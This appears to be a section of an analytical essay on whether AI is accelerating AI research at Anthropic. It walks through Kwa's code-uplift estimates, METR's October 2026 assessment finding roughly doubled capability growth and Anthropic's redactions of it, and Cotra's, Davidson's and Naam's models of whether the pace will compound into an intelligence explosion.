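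Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to calculate how much researcher uplift a given increase in code represents. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this uplift serial labour acceleration. An uplift of 4 means that AI helps as much as making all employees four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

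In Kwa's simplest model, coding and other work matter equally:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If other work stays the same, writing eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Faster researchers still need compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rough relation from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research and development is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold uplift in labour makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold uplift.

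Assuming that code and other work are harder to substitute for each other changes the answer less than one might expect. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and researchers had spent half their time on each, they could at most have doubled their code, so the eightfold increase rules out a strict bottleneck. For a slightly milder bottleneck to fit the increase, researchers would have to code at least 23 times as fast while spending no more than about 17% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible.

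The larger uncertainty is whether the new code is as useful as the old. In a small METR trial with early 2025 tools, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for the extra lines lowers the uplift from 2.8 to about 2.1. Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Because of these "Cadillac tasks", as Tom Cunningham calls them, the speedup on the tasks people now choose overstates the value they gain.

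Kwa says that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. One of them, Nate Rush, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave around 2.7 times as much real code and an uplift of 1.6, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5. Kwa's calculation leaves out any help from AI with work other than coding, so the true figure could be higher.

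People's own estimates also show a larger gain in activity than in value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR has tentative reasons to think even these answers are too high.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far, and was published on 5 November 2026, after Chan, Trammell, Kirgis, Kwa and Naam wrote. It measures how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is closer to the quantity in the growth model than a count of tokens or lines of code.

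Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code written and what Anthropic spent on running agents. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

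METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

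METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Compute may still have contributed to progress, but its growth didn't speed up in a way that would explain it.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it is very unsure of the number. With the 1.9 figure, that would mean AI's help added about 0.7 to the pace and other causes added about 0.2. Those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

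It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It presents this finding as uncertain too, because the assessment of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is twice the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

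### How far to trust the doubling

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because the usual method understates Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The result also depends on recent models that outsiders can't test. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier acceleration figure of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

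According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if the normal pace was really 12 points, the ratio is about 1.6. Larger token budgets or a better harness can also raise index scores, and readers can do little to check how much these contributed.

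Readers have little means of checking the evidence because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed the reasons behind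 it. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press mention some disagreement within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR also depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics therefore question whether METR can act as a check on the company, and quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

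In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and said the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

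*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, while the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

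Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and hasn't seen the full version.

Capabilities improve through better software and more training compute. Suppose compute used to contribute half of the progress and still contributes the same amount. For total progress to double, software progress would have to triple, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If compute used to contribute only a third, software progress would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

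Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiments haven't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, so an increase of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about 10 times because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

The squaring makes this result very sensitive to METR's figure. With compute contributing half of the original progress, and without the last adjustment, the chain gives:

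| Overall pace | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is only weak support, because the range is so wide and METR has a low opinion of the polls. Doing the calculation in reverse, with Kwa's July uplift of 2.8, would give an overall pace of only 1.3. The two estimates needn't conflict, since the models had improved by October and Kwa counted only coding, but his calculation doesn't confirm METR's doubling.

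Cotra also explains that the uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace. If ideas get harder to find with each improvement, doubling the pace of improvement also doubles how quickly they get harder to find. In a version of the model without experiments, a company that needed 50% more labour each year to hold its old pace would need 125% more each year to hold the doubled one. It can't hire people that fast, so most of the increase has to come from better AI.

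### Whether the pace keeps rising

If the uplift grows faster than that, the pace rises again. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. The calculation assumes that today's acceleration will compound, and she also says the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence.

Davidson, who works at Forethought, separates this question from how soon AI will be able to do all AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, published on 12 November, moves strongly towards an earlier date for full automation, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

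- Better models supply more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in labour.
- More labour produces more research, if experiments don't hold it back. He changed his mind only a little here. The doubling counts against the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, but compute could still become one later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers with a fixed number of chips might never find them.
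- More research produces better models. Reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while, which suggests that this link is somewhat stronger than he had thought.

Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration still can't dismiss it altogether. If labour didn't rise much, the same research must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link. This holds only if progress actually sped up. Davidson makes that condition explicit in his revised version of 18 November, where he takes METR's report "at face value".

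*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion on 27 September, before METR published. Naam's later post on agent swarms summarises that piece's estimate that the software feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If he means the ratio of a to β, which has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself, the ratio would be between 0.1 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, each doubling of software would then take about a third longer than the last. He also argues that even full automation can't sustain the loop if adding AI researchers brings only logarithmic returns.

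METR's report is better evidence about the current pace than the OpenAI figures Naam used, because it measures the models the research produced. But the pace can double even if the feedback loop is weak. If a is 0.5, a one-time tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress 3.2-fold. If labour and experiments then stay at that level and β is also 0.5, the pace falls back to where it started once the software is ten times as good. Someone who measured progress soon after the increase would see a large acceleration even though the gains were not compounding.

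Since the report appeared, several forecasters have predicted much faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Much of this change comes from the redacted report itself, so the new forecasts add little independent support for it.

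If compute keeps growing at about the same rate, the growth model implies that a pace climbing well above 2 over the next year of models would support Cotra's extrapolation, while a fall back towards 1 would suggest a one-time boost. A steady 2 would mean that AI's contribution is growing just fast enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. It may take more than a year to distinguish these cases, since METR's interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
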